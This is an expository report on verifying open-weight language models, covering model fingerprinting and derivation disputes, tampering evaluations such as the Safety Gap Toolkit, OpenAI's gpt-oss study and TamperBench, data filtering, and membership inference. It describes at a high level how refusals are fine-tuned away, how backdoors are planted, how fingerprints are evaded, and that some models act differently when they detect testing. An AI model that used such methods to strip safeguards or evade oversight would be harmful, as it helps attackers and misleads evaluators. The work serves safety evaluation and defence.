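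Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat both tests by shuffling its hidden units after fine-tuning, which doesn't affect its performance. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust test that uses two sets of weights in each layer whose units must be shuffled in the same way. The tester matches the two models' units separately for each set, then checks whether the two matchings agree. This still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch, but the result is no longer an exact p-value. When they trained two unrelated models on the same data, the robust test gave 0.027 at one stage, so a tester using the customary threshold of 0.05 would have wrongly concluded that the models were related. Related models give much smaller values, so a tester can use a far stricter threshold.

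Detection rates vary widely between methods. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compared five methods on one benchmark, setting each to wrongly link 1 per cent of unrelated model pairs. The methods detected between 37 and 100 per cent of the related pairs. Their own method detected every related pair, but none of the benchmark's models had rearranged attention layers, which is one way to disguise a copy. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of changes might escape detection.

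### Planted fingerprints and black-box tests

A developer who expects unauthorised copying can mark a model before release. In *Instructional Fingerprinting*, the developer trains the model to respond with a fixed word to secret keys, which are strings that no ordinary user would type. If a suspect model answers a key with that word, it probably came from the marked one. This training took less than a minute for a model with 13 billion parameters. The method worked on all eleven models in the main tests, and fine-tuning erased none of the fingerprints.

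Despite these results, a developer might still falsely claim somebody else's model by searching for a string that happens to make it produce the right word. *Instructional Fingerprinting* acknowledges that preventing this may require a trusted third party, who could hold the keys from before release. Developers also can't add a fingerprint to weights they have already released without one.

Casper and colleagues describe watermarks that a developer adds to a model's weights, for example as a faint pattern of noise. The developer can later check a suspect file for the watermark. These watermarks identify a model, unlike the better-known ones that identify generated text or images. Some weight watermarks survive many kinds of modification, but distillation or a combination of modifications can defeat them.

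Rare training data can serve as an accidental fingerprint. According to Zhang and Goldstein, investigators in 2024 tested the model Llama3-V on oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, to see whether it came from one of the MiniCPM models. Bin Adil and Aamir list Llama3-V among the proven cases of copying.

A black-box test uses only a model's answers, so it works even if the suspect model's weights are secret. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the source model consistently gets wrong. Unrelated models often give the same correct answers, but they are less likely to share an unusual mistake. Zhang and colleagues ask the suspect each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and count how often it makes the same mistake as the source.

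Stemma, a method for detecting whether two models are related, was tested on 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it detected 87.8 per cent of the related pairs, while four earlier methods detected between 7 and 19 per cent. Much of that gap came from the format of the prompts. When every model received plain prompts, the best detection rate among the earlier methods rose to 81.6 per cent, compared with 89.8 per cent for Stemma.

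An error rate of 1 per cent is too high for screening large numbers of models. If a verifier tests 10,000 models and ten are derivatives, Stemma would find about nine of them and wrongly flag about 100 others, so more than nine in ten of the flagged models would be false positives. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a score as the only basis for attribution. They also didn't test Stemma against an opponent who knows the method and changes a model's answers to the kind of questions it uses, most of which come from a public exam set. Nor would a positive result prove that a hosted service runs a particular set of weights, because a fine-tuned relative would probably pass too.

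### Scale, merging and distillation

Comparing every model on a large platform with every other is impractical. A million models form about 500 billion pairs (1,000,000 × 999,999 ÷ 2). Casper and colleagues write of "millions" of comparisons for a platform such as Hugging Face, which understates the number. If all the pairs were unrelated, a test with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would wrongly link about five billion of them.

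Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, instead compares each suspect model with 37 well-known base models. It reads samples from the same positions in every model's weights, so for a model with seven billion parameters it needs 100 to 300 megabytes rather than 15 gigabytes, and takes about two minutes. On a small benchmark, it identified the correct parent for all 13 derivatives and produced no false positives in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. With so few comparisons, its true false-positive rate could still be almost 3 per cent. It also cannot identify a parent outside its list.

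A "no match" verdict doesn't prove that two models are unrelated. In Bin Adil and Aamir's tests, one documented derivative got that verdict because its developer had enlarged the model from 32 layers to 48, and the tool can't yet align models of different depths.

Merged models have several parents, which many methods don't allow for. If the tester can name the candidates, the tool modelDNA can sometimes work out which ones were merged and in what proportions. For a merge of three models in published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but classed the result as ambiguous, partly because two of the parents were nearly alike. If the tester omits a true parent, the tool may give weight to more distant ancestors, and the estimated proportions then don't describe how the model was made.

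Distillation trains a new model on another model's answers without copying its weights, so comparing weights can't detect it. Zhu and colleagues define a distilled model as independent. Distillation may also remove planted fingerprints. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), five earlier kinds of fingerprint failed in every distillation test. A new kind, which spreads the mark across the model's ordinary answers on a chosen subject, survived when only 5 per cent of the 1,000 training examples concerned that subject. That result comes from one small model, and a copier who avoided the subject might not pick up the mark.

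### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, head of the South Korean start-up Sionic AI, claimed that the Korean company Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Upstage was one of five teams in a government programme that required them to build their models from scratch, and the government was about to eliminate one of the teams.

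Ko's evidence was the similarity of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals inside each layer. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports a similarity of 96.8 per cent in certain sections. Upstage responded the next day with a live-streamed public session in Seoul, where it disclosed the model's training record. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, argued that LayerNorm weights would look alike in any two language models. Digital Today reported that a machine-learning researcher at the technology company Kakao also concluded that Solar had not come from GLM. On 3 January Ko apologised and said he had gone public before doing further cross-checks.

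A small example illustrates Kim's objection. Ko had used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The lists (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 because all their values are close to 1, even though one list is above its average where the other is below. Subtracting each list's average first gives the Pearson correlation, which here is −1, the lowest possible value.

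Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* applies this correction to the real weights. The raw similarity between Solar and GLM was as high as 0.99, but their correlation was only about 0.01. Microsoft's unrelated Phi model also had a raw similarity of 0.99 to both, and a correlation of about 0.02. INTELLECT-3, a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, had a correlation of about 1.0 with that model.

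The corrected analysis removes Ko's evidence of copying, and it is more persuasive because it comes from the accuser's own company. But it doesn't prove that Solar is independent. LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002 per cent of a model of this size, and Sionic AI considers them insufficient to decide the question. The positive evidence that Solar was trained from scratch was the training record, which only Upstage could supply. Anyone who still has doubts can compare the rest of the weights, since both models are public.

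An earlier dispute ended less clearly. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the attention weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7 in the group's own measurements. The group also cited a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported, though a developer can reuse code without reusing weights. Huawei denied building on another company's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The analysis then disappeared from GitHub, and Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party was able to rerun it.

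## Testing a model with its safeguards removed

A verifier can know exactly which model is in a folder without knowing what someone could make it do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports how OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored on long-form questions about creating biological threats. OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts on these questions is 20 per cent. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had fine-tuned to stop refusing, and to get better at biology, scored above that baseline.

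If the released version of a model refuses a request, the tester does not learn whether the model is able to do the task. An attacker can train away the refusals and use whatever ability the model has. A tampering evaluation therefore removes the safeguards from a copy of the model before measuring what the copy can do.

Testers can fine-tune the copy on examples of compliance with harmful requests, edit its weights to suppress refusals, or alter its internal signals while it runs. A thorough tester also tries to add skills, since an attacker may want a model that is better at hacking as well as more willing to help with it. Casper and colleagues note that research has mostly dealt with fine-tuning, although merging, quantization and pruning (deleting some of the weights) can also weaken safeguards.

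### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, put a number on the difference between the two kinds of test. A model's effective dangerous capability is its capacity to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests. They estimate it by multiplying two measurements:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on a hazard test × rate of compliance with harmful requests

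The safety gap is this score after the safeguards are gone, minus the score of the released model.

Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of the hazard test correctly and complies with 10 per cent of harmful requests. Its score is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06. If tampering raises compliance to 95 per cent without changing accuracy, the score becomes 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, and the safety gap is 0.57 − 0.06 = 0.51. If the developer had kept enough dangerous knowledge out of the model to lower its accuracy to 30 per cent, the same tampering would have produced a score of 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285, provided it didn't also restore the knowledge.

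The hazard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The toolkit also records which of the four options the model rates as most probable, so it gets an answer even when the model would have refused. To measure compliance, Dombrowski and colleagues used one AI model to write 1,111 harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and another to judge whether each response complied. They published the requests without answers.

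They applied the toolkit to five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. On the biology questions, accuracy rose with model size from about 55 to about 85 per cent, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. The released models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the harmful biology requests, but with the safeguards removed they complied with up to 95 per cent.

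The released models' scores stayed below 0.05 at almost every size, while the altered models' scores rose as the models grew. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied more often even before it was altered. Someone who tested only the released versions would have concluded that the 405-billion-parameter model was about as safe as the smallest one. The gap between released and altered versions also widened with size in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

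Tampering can also damage a model. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Editing the weights to suppress refusals caused almost no loss in quality.

The score is rough. Because each WMDP question has four options, a model that answered at random and never refused would still score about 0.25. The score also multiplies accuracy on harmless questions by how often the model answers harmful ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it will be too high if models answer the harmful ones less well. The toolkit can alter models of up to about 300 billion parameters on eight H100 graphics processors. Dombrowski and colleagues had to fine-tune a compressed version of the largest Llama separately, and Amazon's Ergo is far bigger.

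### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues at the company tested how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could do a lot of extra training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate the attacker, they used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers.

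OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks biological and chemical capability, cyber capability and AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues tested the first two. They left out self-improvement because the model was not close to the framework's "High" level and extra fine-tuning seemed unlikely to change that. In biology, a model rated High gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

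One round of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving general ability. Wallace and colleagues then made a biology version and a cyber version. They trained the biology version on specialist material and gave it a web browser during training. They trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text. They compared both versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, and also compared the biology version with human experts.

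The table combines their results with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Experts: about 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | Experts' consensus answers: 80%; a strong individual expert: 63% | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Experts: 54% | Below |
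| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | A strong individual expert: 36.4% | Below |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | OpenAI o3 | 3 percentage points below |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | OpenAI o3: no scenario solved | No scenario solved |

In biology, much of the improvement came from removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser. Neither change helped in cybersecurity, because the original model had never refused the test tasks and the fine-tuned model rarely found anything useful online. The fine-tuned model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise the cybersecurity scores, but none added more than four points.

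Sources differ slightly on how the fine-tuned model compares with o3 on tacit knowledge. Wallace and colleagues put it one point ahead, whereas the model card puts o3 ahead, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss-120b 1.2 points behind. One likely reason is that Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version and the model card covers the released one. Either difference is small compared with the uncertainty of several points in some of these tests.

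OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either domain. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

Three outside reviewers examined the method before release: the non-profit SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI says they made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11. METR (2025) made 17 of these. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR counted eight, probably because it classes one as only partly addressed.

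For a verifier, METR's most important request was for clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but disclosed neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. OpenAI also did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was wise, or to consider an attacker with more resources than Wallace and colleagues had assumed. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though it says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

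OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned copies and described the training only in outline. This is sensible, but it prevents anyone from repeating the exact experiment. Outsiders can run their own version on the published weights, but they couldn't tell from any score whether their model was above or below OpenAI's threshold.

### TamperBench: 21 models and nine attacks

OpenAI studied one model in depth, while *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same nine attacks to 21 smaller models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. These models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Other researchers had trained five of them, all versions of one Llama model, to resist tampering.

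Two of the attacks imitate how a company might accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless company data. Five others fine-tune the model on harmful material in different ways, one of them in several languages, and another plants a backdoor. The last disturbs the model's internal signals while it runs, without changing the weights.

For each attack on each model, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of training settings, about 7,500 runs in all. An automated judge scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing it was. The researchers kept the most harmful result for each attack, but only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, had dropped by no more than a tenth. Without that condition, the search can select models that comply with every request but are useless.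 In one case, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

Two numbers summarise each model. The worst-case score is the highest from any attack, and it exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. The average across the malicious attacks indicates how hard an attacker would have to search for one that works. Among undefended models with 7 billion to 8 billion parameters, the worst-case scores were 0.86 to 0.90 and the averages 0.82 to 0.85, so an attacker would hardly need to search. The most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with tricks from jailbreaks, the prompts people use to stop a chatbot from refusing. Even harmless fine-tuning made models more harmful, but disturbing the internal signals had comparatively little effect on the 7-billion and 8-billion-parameter models.

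None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks without severely reducing the model's capability. Of the five defended Llama models, the one trained with the CRL method had a lower harmfulness score than the undefended model after harmless fine-tuning (0.26 against 0.35), but both averaged 0.85 under malicious attack. The TAR method lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

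Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three base models. Four of the defences left the average malicious score within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' general ability to almost nothing and still left average malicious scores of at least 0.70. The seventh, TAR, helped slightly on one of the three models.

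In a smaller trial, being larger did not protect two models from harmful fine-tuning. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 afterward, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

These scores measure whether a model will help, not whether its instructions would work, and the judge gives higher scores to answers that sound convincing. TamperBench therefore provides good evidence about refusal training but much weaker evidence about danger. To assess danger, a tester also needs to measure accuracy. The experiments don't cover models that never learned the dangerous knowledge.

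### What the result bounds

A tester reports the highest score from the attacks they tried. An attacker can try those and others, so for anyone with at least the tester's skill and resources:

highest score found in testing ≤ highest score the attacker could reach

The reported figure is thus a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve. OpenAI describes its cyber results as likely lower bounds in the model card. Wallace and colleagues say a better-equipped attacker might do better, for example by collecting more varied training data, building more elaborate tools around the model, or putting back the documents OpenAI had filtered out. The same figure may be too high for an amateur, who has no access to OpenAI's training system.

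Simply giving a model more attempts can raise its score. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their cyber model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

A tampering evaluation usually does not underestimate what people can extract from a model with prompts alone. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each had undergone unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget something, in this case hazardous biology. The researchers attacked every version with five prompt-based methods and six kinds of tampering. On 64 of the 65, the better of two fine-tuning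 attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 of the 65 as a private prompt attack from AISI that the defences' developers had not seen.

The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for the original model and four of the unlearning methods. Guessing would score 0.25.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
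|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Fine-tuning recovered nearly all the knowledge that representation rerouting seemed to have removed when the model was tested only with prompts. Every method that left the model generally usable failed within 16 training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. For six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 percentage points. TAR resisted best, but its model often had difficulty writing fluently.

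The relationship between the two kinds of attack isn't guaranteed to hold. Prompts did better than tampering on a few versions and on the original model (first row of the table), and all the models Che and colleagues tested for unlearning descend from one fairly small model. A developer who wants to know how a closed model might fail against prompts nobody has invented yet still gets a more cautious estimate by tampering with a copy than by trying another few hundred prompts. For an open-weight model, the estimate is cautious only about attackers who don't tamper. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, which could make any measured score too low.

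### Why durable safeguards fail on retest

TAR is typical of defences that their developers report to be robust and other researchers later find to be vulnerable. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced the method, which simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model to withstand them. Its developers described it as the first to prove robust in their own red-teaming. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and a second defence, RepNoise. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, that work showed that small changes in an attacker's training settings could remove safeguards of this kind.

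When an attack fails in testing, the result applies only to the settings tested. An attacker can try others until something works, which is why Hossain and colleagues searched 40 combinations of settings for each attack. In their experiments, the results for a defence called Booster depended heavily on the strength of the attack. Against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data, a tuned version of Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but against full-strength fine-tuning the score was at least 0.82 with every version they tried. A developer could therefore report the first result accurately and still mislead readers by leaving out the second.

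Stopping the attack early can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further* that researchers usually limit the attack to a fixed amount of training, although someone who holds the weights can keep going. They tested six defences on four open-weight models and continued the harmful fine-tuning for three passes through the data. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The defences often delayed or disrupted the attack, but in most cases their effect wore off.

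Casper and colleagues estimate that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, whereas the best defences last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Those figures are in different units, and the two claims could agree, because one step usually processes a batch of examples. For instance, 300 steps with 64 examples each would use 19,200 examples. Hossain and colleagues quote both figures as steps, which makes the discrepancy look larger than the original wording supports. The retests themselves are better evidence that reported durability is unreliable.

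The number of training steps an attack takes is a poor measure of protection, since Casper and colleagues observe that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It would be more useful to know how much money, time and expertise the least demanding successful attack required, and how much of the model's general ability survived. Collecting suitable harmful data might be a bigger obstacle than computing power, but Casper and colleagues consider that an open question.

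### How rarely developers report such tests

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, written for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review how developers evaluated open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that existing evaluation practices, mostly designed for closed models, miss the particular risks of open ones, and they propose approaches proportional to those risks. Only one of the 37 model families they reviewed fulfilled all of the approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none of them.

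Earlier disclosures also gave little detail. When Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed them in mid-2025, Meta had said it assessed Llama for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but had given no methods or results. Alibaba had published a short safety evaluation of Qwen 2.5, apparently run with the safeguards in place. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for its models.

Outsiders who run the test with tools such as TamperBench and the Safety Gap Toolkit should read the model's licence first. Casper and colleagues report that some major developers of open-weight models don't consistently promise legal protection to good-faith safety researchers, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

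### Marginal risk

A high score after tampering doesn't settle whether a developer should have released the model, because the release may change little if attackers could already download an equally capable one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records a broad consensus that openness should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how far a release raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. On this view, a stripped model's score is hard to interpret without measurements of the alternatives.

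The objection is sound within its limits, but it is a reason to run more tampering evaluations, because the alternative models need to be tested in the same way. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models, because they lacked the capacity to do the same for each. They therefore underestimated what an attacker could get from the rivals, and probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what an attacker could already do.

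The comparison with o3 may understate the risk added by releasing the weights. It used a version of o3 that did not refuse biology requests, as an upper estimate of what someone could extract from the public service with jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. Ordinary customers did not have access to that version, and OpenAI could monitor and ban them. If jailbreaks recovered less than the full capability, an open-weight model slightly weaker than o3 could still have given attackers capabilities they could not get from the public service.

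Models with equal scores can pose different risks. Wallace and colleagues note that their comparison ignores how easy a model is to use and fine-tune. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, so it is accessible to more people than a model with the same score that needs a rack of processors.

Marginal risk also depends on when it is measured. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open-weight comparison. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the study, and after including them OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The same weights would have looked more dangerous a few weeks earlier. By October 2026 the baseline had risen much further. In August 2025 gpt-oss could not complete any simulated network attack unaided. A later report, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, describes how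 GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates.

Small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a hazard test and every developer agrees to release nothing more than 3 points above the best model already available. After ten releases, none of which can be reversed, the best score could be 70 even though every developer kept to the rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns about this kind of accumulation across successive releases whose individual risks seem acceptable. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

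A verifier can guard against this drift by comparing each new model with two baselines, the best open-weight model available on the day of release and one from a fixed earlier date. The verifier first tampers with all three models, using the same budget for each. The second comparison remains possible as long as someone keeps a copy of the older model's weights.

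## Checking claims about training data and training runs

A tampering evaluation measures what people could do with a finished model. Developers also make claims about how they built it, such as that they removed hazardous documents from the training data, never used a certain author's books, or kept the training run below a legal threshold for computing power. Training is over by the time anyone can download the weights, but it leaves traces in them, and for some claims these traces are good evidence.

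### Claims that hazardous material is missing

A developer may filter training data to keep a model from learning dangerous material. To test whether this works, researchers have to train models from scratch with and without the filter, which few people outside the large companies can afford. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did so in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens (units of text, often parts of words). The first 500 billion tokens came from a public collection of web text, and the last 50 billion from a mix with more instructional and specialist material.

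The filter has two stages. The first keeps, without further review, any document containing fewer than two key terms from a list that Llama 3.3 70B extracted from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. About 92 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training passed at this stage. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the remaining documents and removes those it classifies as hazardous. The classifier needed about 0.83 per cent as much computing power as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 processors.

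O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The strong version of their filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two listed terms. This removed 8.42 per cent of documents in the main phase and 9.36 per cent in the final phase. The weak version followed the same rule in the main phase and used the classifier only in the final phase, where it removed 4.96 per cent. Casper and colleagues note that many of the removed documents were harmless.

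O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with the biology questions from WMDP. Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46 per cent of these questions right, against 25 per cent for random guessing, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder test of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options. On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no noticeable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

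The filtered models also withstood far more tampering than models with other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on text about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the models resisted throughout, whereas attackers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. This protection is still modest in absolute terms, since the attack took only about 17 hours on two H200 processors. Obtaining suitable data may be the bigger obstacle, as the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make.

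A filtered model can still use hazardous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

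These results cover one subject and one fairly small size of model, and they measure factual knowledge rather than the ability to build anything. Other developers have reported weaker effects. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The filtering cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 per cent relative to the random baseline. For example, if guessing scored 25 per cent and an unfiltered model scored 55, a cut of that size would remove a third of the model's 30-point advantage, leaving it at 45.

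OpenAI reused its GPT-4o data filter for gpt-oss and also cut several biology datasets to about half their usual share, but the effect was too small to detect. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. This is perhaps unsurprising, because a model can still learn most of what is in a large biology collection from half of it. The comparison is better evidence about the halving than about the filter.

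So a developer can truthfully announce that it filtered its data and still release a model with as much knowledge as before. Model cards often leave out how much data the developer removed. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, said of private AI companies, "They are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything."

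### What a gap in knowledge can prove

If an outsider finds that a model shows no knowledge of a topic such as altering viruses, that is evidence that the developer filtered its training data. But later training might have suppressed the knowledge, or the data might never have contained it. The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* suggest ways to narrow down the explanation.

Fine-tuning tends to restore knowledge that was only suppressed. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the ones that relied on circuit breaking alone quickly regained their knowledge of hazardous biology, while the ones trained on filtered data didn't. A verifier can run the same test on any downloaded model. If fine-tuning on harmless text restores the knowledge, the model already had it, but if thousands of steps on relevant text barely help, the model probably never learned it.

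The verifier should also test neighbouring subjects. If a model does well in college biology but badly on the hazardous parts, the gap looks deliberate, whereas a model that does badly on both may just be weak. A careless tester could mistake a weak small model for a filtered one. For example, O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their unfiltered model when it reached 50 per cent on the original WMDP biology test, only four points above the score from always choosing the longest answer.

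Neither test can show why the knowledge was missing from the data. O'Brien and colleagues knew that their filter was responsible because they had trained an otherwise identical model without it. Commercial developers rarely publish an unfiltered model for comparison. The cause may not matter much for limiting harm, since the model lacks the knowledge either way, but it matters if a verifier has to confirm that the developer filtered the data as promised.

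These checks also work only when the filtering targets knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering can durably keep a model from learning a whole scientific field, but does not durably prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. A model can learn to produce rude language from almost any text, whereas the details of a laboratory method appear in relatively few documents. A model that can still produce insults is therefore weak evidence against a developer's claim to have filtered out toxic text.

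### Claims that a particular work was not used

Authors, publishers and people whose letters or medical records have ended up online may want to know whether a model trained on a particular text. Membership inference tries to answer this by measuring how predictable the model finds the text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The usual summary is the average loss:

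average loss = −(1/n) × the sum of log p(token | all earlier tokens), over the text's n tokens

If the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 50 per cent, the average loss is about 0.69, compared with about 0.11 at 90 per cent. An unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on the text.

It is hard to decide what counts as an unusually low loss. A standard contract or a predictable love story will have a low loss even if the model has never seen it. A tester therefore needs comparison texts that are similar in style and that the model can't have trained on. Texts written after training ended meet the second condition, but they may use newer words and mention newer events, in which case the test partly measures a text's age. A document that the model saw once among trillions of tokens may also leave hardly any trace. The losses for seen and unseen documents therefore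 overlap, and a result for a single document is usually only suggestive.

Extraction gives much stronger evidence because it requires the model to reproduce the text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through each book. The experiments used 394 days of processor time.

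The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is usually tiny. Even if the model assigned each correct token a 90 per cent probability, it would produce a 50-token continuation correctly only about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires about 87 per cent per token. Someone with the weights can calculate these probabilities directly, without generating thousands of answers to find a match.

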